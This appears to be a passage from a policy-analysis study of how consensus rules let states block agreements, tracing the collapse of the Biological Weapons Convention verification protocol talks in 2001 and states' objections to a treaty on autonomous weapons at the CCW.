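At the Third Review Conference in 1991, the United States blocked other members' proposal to negotiate a legal agreement supplementing the treaty. According to Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, the United States argued that verifying compliance was extraordinarily difficult at best and that an international body certainly could not do it. As a compromise, it accepted a group of scientific experts, known as VEREX, who would report on whether possible verification measures were feasible but would not negotiate.

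VEREX considered 21 verification measures and reported in 1993. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the report as positive about the measures' feasibility, while Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive. The study kept verification under discussion while supporters of a protocol waited for American policy to change.

The US position changed after Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992. His administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but concluded that a protocol could still deter violations by making biological work more open to outsiders. In September 1994, BWC members held a special conference in Geneva and created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

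The group's mandate also needed consensus, so it included something for everyone who might have objected. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance. A second element would build on the existing confidence-building measures. Russia demanded work on definitions of terms and "objective criteria" in return for its support, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries, insisted on measures to carry out Article X, the treaty's promise of technology exchange. Such a package can win unanimous approval, but it also let each group withhold its consent until it was satisfied with its own part. Ward argues that other states would have done so even if the United States had not rejected the draft.

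The United States had helped to write this mandate. It submitted a proposal for a mandatory regime with short-notice inspections covering commercial, academic and government sites. Donald Mahley, a US delegate, told the conference that all the measures should be legally binding and that declarations and facility visits would provide "a solid foundation for the verification regime". In 2001, as ambassador, Mahley announced that his government could not accept the outcome.

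### Six years of drafting

The Ad Hoc Group first met in 1995. Around 55 states took part regularly, while the BWC had 144 members by the end of the talks. In July 1997 the group moved to a "rolling text", a single draft revised at each session, with square brackets around disputed wording. By early 2001 the draft had grown to 343 pages and contained about 1,400 brackets.

Some governments contributed far more to the drafting than others. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) counts more than 450 working papers, including 78 from South Africa, 44 from the United Kingdom, 27 from Russia and 16 from the United States. Although it submitted fewer papers, the United States appeared to support a protocol. Clinton told the UN General Assembly in 1996 that members should aim to finish it by 1998. In July 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in calling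 for a protocol with declarations, visits, investigations and a small permanent organisation.

On 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock over the bracketed passages by presenting a "composite text" of about 210 pages, with a compromise he had chosen on each disputed point. According to Jenni Rissanen, an analyst who followed the talks in Geneva, Tóth said he meant the text to make "all delegations unhappy", as a sign that everyone had given something up.

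### What the composite text would have required

The system was based on mandatory declarations. According to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001), each state would first have summarised any offensive programme it ran between 1946 and the BWC's entry into force for that state, with more detail on the last ten years of that period. It would also have declared its defensive programmes from the ten years before the protocol took effect.

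States would then have made annual declarations of current activities, covering biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, work with listed agents and toxins, and certain production plants. Thresholds limited the number of sites to declare. A biodefence site doing relevant research, for example on how microbes cause disease or spread through the air, would have needed a full declaration if it had more than 15 staff or used 15 person-years of effort. Smaller sites with more than two staff would have given less information. According to surveys that Pearson and colleagues collected, Canada would have had 30 to 50 sites of all kinds to declare, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total.

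A new organisation would have checked the declarations, partly through visits to randomly selected sites. Up to four visitors would have spent at most two days at a site, and no country would have received more than seven of these "transparency visits" a year. The visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, not to catch a determined cheat. The host government would have decided how much access to give, and the visitors could not have commented in their report on requests the government had refused.

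A separate procedure dealt with doubts about a particular declaration. If, for example, one state believed that another had left a large fermentation plant out of its declaration, the declaring state could choose between ordinary consultations and a formal clarification procedure. Under the formal procedure, it had 30 days to answer in writing, and a meeting would follow if the answer was unsatisfactory. The organisation's director-general could then suggest that the state invite a visit. If it offered none within 21 days, the matter went to the Executive Council, a committee of member states, which could order a visit by a two-thirds vote if it failed to reach consensus.

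The draft protocol provided for investigations of suspected violations, but delegations had argued for years over how to start one. Many Western states wanted a "red-light" rule, under which an investigation goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Many non-aligned states preferred a "green-light" rule, which requires a vote in favour. Tóth used both. If a state reported a biological attack on its own territory, only a three-quarters majority could stop the investigation. An investigation of a suspect facility needed approval by a simple majority. If 40 council members voted, an attack investigation could go ahead with 11 supporters, while a facility investigation would need 21.

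Members had to negotiate the protocol by consensus but would have carried it out by majority vote. No country on the Executive Council could have vetoed an investigation the way a permanent member of the Security Council can.

The organisation would have had a conference of all members, the Executive Council and a technical secretariat. The composite text would also have required governments to regulate transfers of dangerous agents and equipment, and to report on how they did so. Another article provided for cooperation in peaceful biology, overseen by a committee.

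The protocol would have entered into force 180 days after 65 states had ratified it, including a minimum number from each of six regions. It did not require any particular country to ratify. Rissanen contrasts this with the treaty banning nuclear tests, which 44 named states must ratify, so any one of them can hold it up. Tóth's text could therefore have taken effect without the United States, provided the Ad Hoc Group adopted it first.

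### The last two sessions

When the group discussed the composite text in April and May 2001, about forty countries supported using it as the basis for further work. China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka asked to return to the rolling text, but by the end of the session several of them were commenting on Tóth's proposals. Tóth said that definitions, declarations, visits, transfers, investigations and entry into force still needed agreement. On the last day he reported that positions on export controls were still "very far apart".

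The US delegation hardly spoke at this session. President George W. Bush had taken office in January, and his administration was reviewing its policy. Iran's delegation warned that it would not accept making concessions only to be "surprised at the last stage". The American press was already reporting that the government was preparing to reject the draft, according to Rissanen's *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* (2001).

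The final session opened on 23 July. Over the first two days, delegations speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states said that the composite text should be the basis for the political decisions needed to adopt a protocol before the review conference in November. Two more states spoke in support on the morning of 25 July. Mahley then said that the United States could not support the text, "even with changes". *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen 2001) called this a double rejection because it covered both the draft and any further effort to negotiate such an agreement.

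The protocol faced obstacles besides American opposition. Countries that accepted the text as the basis for decisions could still dispute its contents, and the dispute about export controls was serious. *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, the Arms Control Association's review of Jez Littlewood's book on the talks, quotes his judgement that the protocol "was not as close to completion as some post-collapse assessments actually claim". Littlewood nevertheless considered the United States the principal cause of the failure. Other countries might have refused Tóth's compromises in August, but the American decision meant they never had to say so.

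### Mahley's objections and the replies

The State Department published Mahley's statement in full in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). Graham Pearson and Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford and Nicholas Sims of the London School of Economics answered it section by section the following month. They wrote as strong advocates of the protocol and called the rejection "a huge mistake".

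Mahley argued mainly that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance. He said the planned visits were unlikely to produce useful, accurate and complete information. He added that the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and had concluded that even these would fall short. Pearson and colleagues replied that no inspection under any arms control treaty produces complete information. They compared the protocol with the BWC alone, under which members have patchy, voluntary reports, no visits and no way to investigate a suspect facility.

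That comparison answers the claim that the protocol would add nothing, but it does not show whether what the protocol added was worth the burden, or whether a weak system would give false reassurance, as American officials also argued. The disagreement was partly about the protocol's purpose. Mahley wanted it to uncover illicit activity, while Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the 1994 mandate was only to strengthen the treaty's effectiveness and improve its implementation.

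He also doubted that declarations could cover enough of the relevant sites. He said the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of facilities that could be useful to a weapons programme, and that they changed often. The protocol, he argued, would therefore collect declarations from an almost random set of facilities and then visit a random sample of that set, mostly in countries least likely to be making weapons.

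Pearson and colleagues had a good answer on the choice of sites. The thresholds covered the most relevant facilities, and American negotiators had secured cuts in the number of biodefence and production sites covered. It was inconsistent to ask for a shorter list and then reject the protocol because the list was incomplete. Their answer on deterrence was weaker. They argued that a state planning to cheat would probably stay out of the protocol for fear of exposure, which partly concedes Mahley's point that the visits would happen elsewhere. They added that a state that joined and then cheated could never be sure of escaping notice.

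They assumed 2,500 declared facilities worldwide and calculated that the organisation would make random visits to 3.6% of them each year. That is 90 visits, so an average site could expect one about every 28 years. The planned rate under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) was 8% for one class of commercial plants and 0.1% for another, much larger class. At 3.6% a year, random visits would not have worried a determined violator much. Any deterrent effect would have depended more on clarification visits and investigations, which members could direct at a particular suspicion.

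Mahley thought the negotiators had been wrong to take the CWC as their model. Economics and safety limit the production of key chemical ingredients to a fairly small number of recognisable plants, he said, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could serve a weapons programme. Pearson and colleagues replied that the CWC does not cover every relevant plant either. A site that makes less than a set quantity of a listed chemical need not declare it, and a plant that could make such chemicals but does not is also exempt. They also noted that both conventions ban toxins, so the two fields overlap. These corrections are fair, but the difference Mahley described remains, because a plant that produces a biological agent can look just like a vaccine plant.

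Mahley also objected that visits could expose confidential business information, even through the layout of a production line, and that a company using its right to withhold information might look guilty. He argued that the biodefence declarations would reveal too much about legitimate American work while still leaving a cheat enough undeclared facilities to hide in.

The replies on this point were the strongest because they drew on experience. Governments had reported in eleven working papers on practice visits to vaccine plants, pharmaceutical sites and two biodefence facilities, and Pearson and colleagues concluded that the risk to sensitive information was minimal. They estimated that industry in a country with many declared sites would receive perhaps four visits a year, while the US Food and Drug Administration alone carried out about 22,000 inspections a year. The hosts of the practice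 visits were willing, so the trials are weaker evidence about hostile visits. But in September 2000, Mahley himself had told a congressional subcommittee that inspections under the CWC had not cost the United States sensitive information, and that his government was "confident" of achieving equal protection in biology by the time a protocol was in place.

Mahley added that parts of the text would make it hard to win the Senate's consent to ratification. He did not list them, saying that the other delegations knew them well. Pearson and colleagues complained that the administration had done little to inform the Senate during the negotiations and noted that it had accepted 28 conditions to get the CWC through the Senate. Their criticism left open whether the Senate would have approved the protocol.

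Mahley's objections on export controls were largely to what other delegations had said. One had demanded that "any parallel export control regimes" dissolve once the protocol took effect. The demand was aimed at the Australia Group, whose members informally coordinate export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the composite text contained no such requirement and instead obliged states to regulate transfers. The American concern had some basis, though. The European Union, which supported the protocol, also objected to Tóth's clauses on consultations over transfers, and Italy feared that they would let other states interfere in its export decisions.

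Mahley also found two kinds of proposals disturbing. Some states wanted to define terms in the BWC, which could narrow its ban, and some wanted to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. Tóth had included a definition of biological weapons in the text but worded it so that it would not amend the treaty. The United States had itself proposed limits on outbreak investigations in February 2001, including a host's right to refuse a sample.

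Finally, he said that none of these concerns was new. Pearson and colleagues contrasted this with Mahley's statement in 1994 and the joint paper of 1998, and asked why the United States had not submitted papers explaining its difficulties. Officials disagreed about whether the change of president explained the rejection. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Secretary of State Colin Powell thought the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for Clinton's National Security Council, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Klotz (2019) notes that the Obama administration later declined to support it, for the same reasons that Bush officials had given.

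The words "even with changes" mattered more to the negotiations than any single objection. If the United States had objected only to particular clauses, it could have bargained over them in the several weeks the group had left. A State Department official said the American review had found 37 problems with the draft, but Mahley said many of the difficulties were inherent in its whole approach. In the veto-player model, no version of the protocol was in the win set, so Tóth had no revision to offer that the United States would accept.

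### Why the others did not go on alone

Pearson and colleagues urged the remaining states to finish the protocol that year without waiting for the United States. The proposal had some merit in theory, because the text did not need US ratification.

The consensus rule was the immediate obstacle because it prevented the Ad Hoc Group from adopting a text over an American objection. The draft's supporters could have taken it to a separate conference, but Whitehair and Brugger report that most countries were unwilling to continue without the United States. Delegates spent the rest of the session on a report about the group's work.

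The positions that governments had taken on entry into force help to explain this reluctance. Iran had wanted the protocol to wait until 50 states with advanced biotechnology had ratified it. China and Germany had wanted it to wait for ratification by the treaty's three depositaries, including the United States, which had the largest declared biodefence programme and a huge biotechnology industry. These governments thought a protocol without the United States was not worth having, or at least too risky, because it would have opened their own laboratories to visits but not American ones.

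Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, writing for the Arms Control Association just before the final session, said that Western allies had already made many concessions to American demands. Those concessions, such as the reduced list of biodefence sites, weakened the protocol, and the allies no longer had a reason to accept them once the United States withdrew. Reopening them would have meant more negotiation with a group that was, in her account, nearly out of patience. The new organisation would also have lost a major contributor. An earlier draft had capped any one country's share of the budget at 25%, and Pearson and colleagues say that the United States wanted a small organisation because it expected to pay much of the cost.

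A holdout can therefore have more power than its formal veto gives it. The consensus rule let the United States block adoption inside the group, and the importance of the United States to the bargain discouraged the other states from trying to adopt the protocol elsewhere. A small state that made the same speech would have had only the veto.

The session ended in the early hours of 18 August without even a final report, Rissanen wrote in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (2001). Delegations agreed on most of the report, including a statement that the group's mandate remained valid, but could not agree on whether to blame the United States, even indirectly.

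### The suspended review conference

The Fifth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November 2001, a few weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed people in the United States. Ninety-one of the 144 members attended. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, began by accusing Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya of violating the treaty, and he named Syria and Sudan, which were not members. As an alternative to the protocol, he proposed mainly national measures, such as criminal laws, controls on access to dangerous microbes and a code of conduct for scientists. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) replied that a government with such suspicions could have called a consultative meeting under Article V, as Cuba had done in 1997.

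Most delegations had given up hope of reviving the protocol soon, but they wanted to keep the Ad Hoc Group's mandate in case American policy changed again. The European Union proposed annual meetings and groups of government experts, without asking for the negotiations to restart. This allowed members to put off the question they disagreed on most, and Tucker, in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*, thought it looked like a workable compromise.

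On 7 December, with less than two hours of the conference left, the United States offered to accept annual meetings, and expert groups that did not negotiate, if the conference terminated the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. No other country favoured ending the mandate. The proposal surprised even close allies, and *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen 2002) reports that EU delegates were angry enough to boycott a meeting of the Western group.

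Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* quotes Bolton defending the timing: "this is the last day, and that's when you negotiate." A State Department official also told Brugger that the conference had been in trouble anyway over how to refer to violations of the treaty, and that others had used the American proposal as an excuse to shut it down. The official's account has some support, since delegations still disagreed about compliance, export controls and several other matters on the final morning. But the United States had softened its wording on compliance that day, and Rissanen understood that the talks on it were making encouraging progress. Tóth, who was also president of the review conference, said afterwards that the final declaration was "95% ready".

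To avoid an open failure, the members agreed by consensus to suspend the conference until November 2002. The BWC's rules of procedure also allowed decisions by vote. If all 91 delegations had voted, 61 could in principle have adopted a declaration that kept the mandate and set up annual meetings. They chose to wait, probably because a declaration that the United States had voted against would have done little to bring it back.

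Consensus also worked against Washington here, since the United States could not end the mandate alone.

### What members settled for in 2002

American opposition hardened before the conference resumed. Meier's *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* reports that in September 2002 Bolton told allies Washington wanted no meetings of members before the next review conference in 2006. He threatened to accuse more states by name unless the resumed session was very short. Avis Bohlen, a former State Department official, later recalled that Bolton "didn't want any negotiating bodies", according to the Arms Control Association.

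Tóth wrote a one-page decision that kept to subjects the United States could accept. Members would meet once a year from 2003 to 2005. The first meeting would cover national laws and the security of dangerous microbes, the second responses to alleged attacks and disease surveillance, and the third codes of conduct for scientists. Many of the topics came from the American proposals of 2001. The meetings could reach conclusions only by consensus, and the decision did not mention a new legal instrument.

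India, Iran, Pakistan, Mexico and Cuba objected. Some developing countries complained that the agenda left almost no room for technology cooperation, and others wanted to know what would happen to the verification negotiations. Western governments presented the text as a take-it-or-leave-it offer because they feared that any change would lose US support. South Africa, which chaired the non-aligned group, lobbied for it, and China had already signalled that it would agree. The critics gave way after four days, during which the full conference met for less than two hours.

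Tóth had become an agenda setter in Tsebelis's sense, and the critics could choose only between three narrow meetings and none. Washington also compromised by accepting meetings it had said it did not want and dropping its demand to end the mandate. The other members lost the open agenda in the European proposal of the year before, which would have allowed annual meetings to explore further ways to strengthen the treaty.

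The conference adopted the page on 14 November 2002 and closed the next day. It was the first BWC review conference to produce no final declaration. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate remained in force, but members scheduled no further sessions.

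## What the refusing states wanted

Under consensus, a state's objection blocks a decision whatever the reason, but the reason affects what, if anything, could persuade that state to agree. States have refused stronger terms in the BWC and the CCW for at least five reasons, and each tends to go with a different way of negotiating.

| Why the state refuses | What it tends to do in the talks | What might win its consent |
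|---|---|---|
| It fears exposure | Tries to limit inspections, and asks for definitions that would protect its own activities | Less intrusive checks, or an end to whatever it is hiding |
| It wants to protect a technological lead | Calls rules premature and offers voluntary ones | Loss of the lead, or a rule that costs its rivals more |
| It is selling its consent | Holds up parts of the text it does not object to | Payment, in aid, trade or wording |
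| It doubts that the measure would work | Rejects the whole approach | Evidence, such as successful trials |
| It expects another state to object | Abstains or speaks vaguely | Unclear until the other state gives way |

A government can have several of these reasons at once. In 2001 the United States argued both that inspections of biological sites would not work and that they would reveal too much. Doubt that a measure would work is also the easiest reason to give in public, because governments rarely announce that they are hiding something or want to stay ahead of their rivals. Official papers therefore probably make doubt look more common than it is. The details a state objects to, and what its officials say afterwards, can be better evidence of its motives, but they usually don't prove them.

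### Ward's case against the BWC mandate

The American refusal of July 2001 ended the protocol talks before any other state had to accept or reject a final text. Ward, deputy head of the US delegation from 1995 until February 2001, argued in 2004 that the talks would have failed anyway.

He traced the failure to the package of aims in the 1994 mandate. He thought two of them, Russia's demand for definitions and the non-aligned states' demands under Article X, were dangerous to the treaty. Because the talks ran on consensus, the states behind these demands could block any protocol that did not meet them.

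In 1995 Russia proposed that the protocol define more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the BWC because it had not known what the words meant. Russia also wanted threshold quantities for pathogens and toxins, below which a facility would count as compliant. If the threshold for anthrax were five grams, a laboratory that grew four grams for use in an attack would pass, although Article I bans any quantity without a peaceful purpose. A small stock also matters more in biology than in chemistry, because a starter culture can grow into a substantial quantity within days.

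Russia tried to restrict investigations too. It first proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise them. It later outlined a long review process that excluded evidence from defectors. It also opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks. The United States replied that this would leave no way to investigate an incident like the 1979 anthrax outbreak near a secret Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk. President Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the facility did offensive work, but the Russian delegation repeated the old Soviet explanation that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

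Ward inferred that Russia was protecting a continuing weapons programme. He has good evidence for the proposals, since he cites the working papers in which Russia made most of them, but weaker evidence for the motive. The US government had reported concerns about Russian compliance throughout the 1990s, but a state with nothing to hide might also want the Security Council in charge, to keep its veto. An innocent reason for excluding defectors' evidence is harder to find.

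Supporters of the protocol had similar suspicions. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, an editorial in the September 2001 issue of *The CBW Conventions Bulletin*, named three Russian military sites that had done offensive work in Soviet times and asked how the United States would resolve its questions about them without an agreed verification system. Ward was worried about the same laboratories, but the editorial used them to argue for a protocol.

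### The price of non-aligned support

The non-aligned states said fairly openly that they wanted something in return for their consent. Tucker describes their demands for technology transfers and freer trade as a quid pro quo for accepting declarations and inspections. Ward reports that some wanted richer members to be legally required to help pay for new laboratories, research institutes and vaccine plants, and that in 1999 they proposed that the new organisation carry out fewer random visits if requests for technical assistance visits exceeded the planned number. In a year with enough requests, it would have made no random visits at all.

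The non-aligned states also wanted a Cooperation Committee to oversee assistance. Western governments disliked the idea but eventually accepted it in principle. The argument then moved to how the committee would make decisions. The non-aligned states wanted majority voting and a regional allocation of seats that would have given them control. The United States wanted the committee open to all members and bound by consensus, so that it could block decisions it disliked.

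The most contentious demand was to limit export controls. Iran, India, Pakistan and China were the main drafters of a scheme under which an exporting state would have to grant a licence once the buyer's government certified that the goods were for peaceful use. If the exporter still refused and consultations failed, the buyer could appeal to a panel of independent experts, whose majority decision would be binding. Existing groups that coordinated export controls, such as the Australia Group, would have to disband.

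Ward's objection to the appeals panel is persuasive. To defend a refusal to sell, the exporter would have to show that the buyer was making biological weapons. It could do that only by handing over intelligence, and perhaps revealing its sources and methods. If it had no conclusive evidence, it would have to sell.

He is less convincing on why the four states wanted this. He suggests that Iran was seeking equipment for a weapons programme, that China may have had similar aims, and that all four hoped to weaken controls on nuclear technology later. He presents these explanations as likely but does not document them. A commercial motive would also fit. Article X promises technology exchange, so a developing country that could not buy a fermenter had reason to complain even if it had never considered making weapons.

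### How far Washington was responsible

Ward's strongest evidence that others would have blocked the protocol comes from the April and May 2001 session, after Tóth presented his composite text. Russia complained that the text lacked the definitions and criteria the mandate called for. It also demanded the removal of outbreak investigations, and China agreed. Pakistan made its support conditional on a right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. Iran indicated there would be no protocol unless members settled the question of transfers. Nine countries, including India and Mexico, called for binding export guidelines. Ward concluded that the text was "dead-on-arrival" and that the United States had given the others a convenient scapegoat.

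The talks may not have been certain to fail. Ward, who had left the delegation the month before Tóth presented the text, described the talks as in disarray when they resumed in July. But in the days before the American refusal, nearly all the participating states accepted the text as the basis for final decisions.

A state that is willing to consent in return for concessions also has good reason to insist until the last day that it will not sign. Ward himself recalled that China and the more radical non-aligned states had challenged the chairman's text at the end of the talks on both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban. They won concessions, and members then completed both treaties. He thought their dissatisfaction was much broader and more intense this time, and he may be right. But their demands in May do not show what they would have accepted in August.

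Russia's demand was probably the hardest to resolve through concessions. A compromise was possible if Russia was only bargaining, but if it was hiding a weapons programme, more technology cooperation would not have made outbreak investigations any safer for it. The outcome therefore depended partly on Russia's motive, which Ward could only infer.

According to the editorial, a majority in the Ad Hoc Group appeared to find Tóth's draft adequate. This does not refute Ward's argument, because one determined government could still have blocked the draft. Littlewood judged that the protocol was further from completion than its supporters claimed, but that the United States was the principal cause of its failure. His judgement fits the evidence better than either side's account, since Ward shows only that agreement would have been uncertain without the American refusal, not that it would have been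 impossible.

Ward clearly sympathizes with the Western states. He presents their demands as arms control, while writing that Russia "plotted" against the treaty and that the mandate let in "Trojan horses". But he also reports that US officials fought from 1995 to 2000 over whether the protocol should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its broad declarations and large inspectorate, or be much more modest. American policy drifted from the modest version towards a mixture of the two, while the European Union held out for the full Chemical Weapons Convention model in the hope that its allies inside the US government would win. Ward thought these divisions ruled out American leadership and prevented the Western states from jointly resisting the demands he considered harmful. That is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that there is no basis for holding the United States ultimately responsible.

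### American companies and biodefence laboratories

Inspections would also have affected the companies that owned many of the plants. Tucker says that scepticism from private industry groups and differences between governments hampered the talks. He attributes the difficulty to what he calls the golden rule of multilateral arms control, that a treaty's rights and duties must apply equally to all members. If the United States wanted inspectors to enter industrial sites in Russia and Iran, it had to let them into American plants too. Companies would have had to put their trade secrets at risk for any gain in security, which would have gone to the public as a whole.

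There is better evidence that companies opposed the inspections than that they determined American policy. According to Ward, the Clinton administration came to support declarations by large-scale producers and random visits to declared sites, despite industry's doubts. The Bush administration then cited trade secrets among its reasons for rejecting the draft. It may have been responding to companies' concerns, or using them to justify a decision it had reached on other grounds.

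The evidence about biodefence is more direct. On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* reported on three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment and was planning to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax. According to the newspaper, officials said that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

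The government regarded the projects as defensive because they would show what an enemy could do. The bomb was the hardest to reconcile with the BWC. Article I allows agents for protective purposes but has no such exception for devices that deliver them. The government could reply that its test model was not designed for hostile use. Outsiders could not judge that reply without knowing what the tests involved, and the inspections the government had just rejected were meant to reduce such uncertainty.

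Fear of exposure is therefore better documented for the United States than for Russia, although the most explicit evidence comes from unnamed officials. This does not show that the American work was illegal, because a government may also hide a lawful programme if describing it would help an enemy or embarrass the country. The *Bulletin* editorial argued that routine declarations of biodefence work would generally reassure other states, but that the same facts, if kept secret and then leaked, could strengthen the position of officials elsewhere who wanted their own weapons programmes.

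### The case that existing law is enough

The states that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons have set out their reasons at greater length. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing negotiations at the 2021 CCW review conference. All four sent their views to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 at the General Assembly's request, and India submitted a working paper to the CCW's expert group in 2025.

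All four states base their positions on international humanitarian law, the general law of war, which already applies to autonomous weapons. Israel considers this law a sufficient framework for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict. Russia saw no convincing reason to adapt the law or impose immediate bans. It had taken much the same position in 2021, calling the existing legal regulation "sufficient".

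Israel also pointed out that international law does not require "human control" over weapons. Supporters of a treaty could agree, because many of them want to add that requirement. Israel argued that human control is not an end in itself, though it may help soldiers comply with existing rules. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether complying with those rules is enough when nobody chooses the particular target.

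The United States had drafted articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom that would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to attack civilians, to cause unavoidably excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible. The articles would spell out existing duties. The United States wanted the expert group to keep clarifying how the law applies before considering whether it had gaps, and did "not believe the time is right" to negotiate a binding instrument.

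By November 2026 the United States had taken a firmer position, proposing that the expert group spend five years on a non-binding instrument. According to *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the United States argued in its paper that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the states that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be excessively harmful by nature or to need new bans.

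The argument that a binding agreement would be slow has some merit, because any CCW amendment requires consensus and then national acceptance. But the United States weakens that argument by proposing to take five years over the non-binding version. The objection to separate regimes would apply to every CCW protocol, since each binds only the states that accept it. If the American articles merely restate existing duties, making them binding would add little to what the United States must already do. It may be reluctant because a binding text restricts a government more than the same words would as guidance, since other states and courts can hold it to them. The United States could reply that duties which already bind it do not need a second treaty.

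### Definitions as a condition

Russia also objects that states have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. In 2024 it proposed defining one as a fully autonomous, unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. On a plain reading, this leaves out munitions that find their own targets. Russia added that states should not single out existing highly automated systems for restrictions, an exemption it had already sought (Russia 2018). Together, the definition and exemption would put most weapons now in service outside any ban.

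Two years later, in a paper on military AI, Russia (2026) wrote that it would be premature even to start discussing prohibitions until states had agreed on a "basic language" by consensus. Wanting a common vocabulary is reasonable, but making it a precondition gives any state another chance to object, since one that dislikes the proposed rules can avoid discussing them by rejecting the definition. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which summarises governments' views, records that several states thought treaty negotiations could begin without an exact definition. Some suggested agreeing on one while drafting the prohibitions.

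Russia's use of definitions here resembles its approach to the BWC in 1995, when definitions could have narrowed an existing broad ban. But the CCW has no specific rule on autonomous weapons to narrow, so arguing over definitions delays one instead.

The United States once thought the expert group did not need a working definition, because the law of war applies to every weapon. By 2024 it had concluded that states disagreed about the outcome because they disagreed about the subject. Its own broad military definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, including ship defence systems that have been in service for decades.

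India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) also asks for a common understanding of what the rules would cover, and would exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use under human supervision. But India supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulations on the use of the rest, which each country would put into effect under its own policies. It objects to rules on the underlying technology, which it regards as neither good nor bad in itself.

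### Precision and the protection of civilians

The most substantial argument against new bans is that they could lead to more civilian deaths. The United States argues that restrictions would slow the development of "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that are more dangerous to bystanders. Better sensors could identify targets more accurately, and an unmanned system can wait longer before firing because no soldier's life is at risk. Russia makes a similar case, adding that machines are not affected by an operator's exhaustion or emotions.

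The United States cites as evidence systems such as the Phalanx gun and Patriot missiles, which shoot down incoming projectiles faster than a human gunner could. These systems are a good argument against banning every weapon with autonomous functions, but they provide much less evidence about weapons that must distinguish fighters from civilians. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the American broadcaster NPR that the technology handles context poorly and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

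The argument also depends on which ban a government has in mind. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. A system that intercepts missiles would normally fall into neither category. To rebut the ICRC's proposal, the United States would need to show that machines that select human targets protect civilians better than the alternatives. The U.S. paper describes how they might, but the real-world systems it cites do not test that claim.

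### Protecting a technological lead

Campaigners and journalists usually explain the opposition more simply. Human Rights Watch said in 2021 that the blocking states were investing heavily in military AI, and *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described the two countries as major arms producers. The papers partly support this explanation. The United States wants to encourage innovation in new types of weapons, and Russia rejects restrictions that would impede "legitimate innovation and technological progress". Both have said openly that they want to keep developing these weapons. It is only an inference, though a plausible one, that they want to do so to stay ahead of particular rivals.

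Russia attributes the same motive to others. It claims in a 2026 paper that standards for "responsible" military AI would preserve the lead of the countries promoting them and hold back countries they consider undesirable. The United States, which launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, is an obvious target. Each government presents its own weapons development as legitimate, and neither has much reason to accept a limit it thinks the other would evade.

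The four governments also favour keeping the subject in the CCW. The United States and Israel warn that forums without consensus or broad participation would lead to fragmented approaches. Russia argues that consensus ensures decisions take account of every state's interests. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one of the organisation's directors accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule against meaningful progress. The governments have put their preference for consensus in writing, but the intention to use it for obstruction is the campaigners' interpretation. Campaigners also suggested that Russia held up the November 2026 review conference over observers to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine, but this too is an inference.

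India voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons (Arora, *India, Autonomous Weapons, And The Effects-Based Premise Of International Humanitarian Law*). Two years later it voted for another resolution and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns (India 2025). The vote did not amount to support for negotiating a treaty. In a separate statement, India favoured binding instruments in principle but said that much more work had to come first, and that it could support a political instrument. Still, changes of wording were enough to win its vote in the General Assembly, which suggests that India is easier to persuade than Russia.

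In the same explanation of its votes, India directly gave a military reason for abstaining on a resolution about the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. It cited the defence needs of states with long borders and said that effective and affordable alternatives would make it much easier to give the mines up. Supporters of a ban can work with a reason like that because they know what would have to change.

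### China and other quiet states

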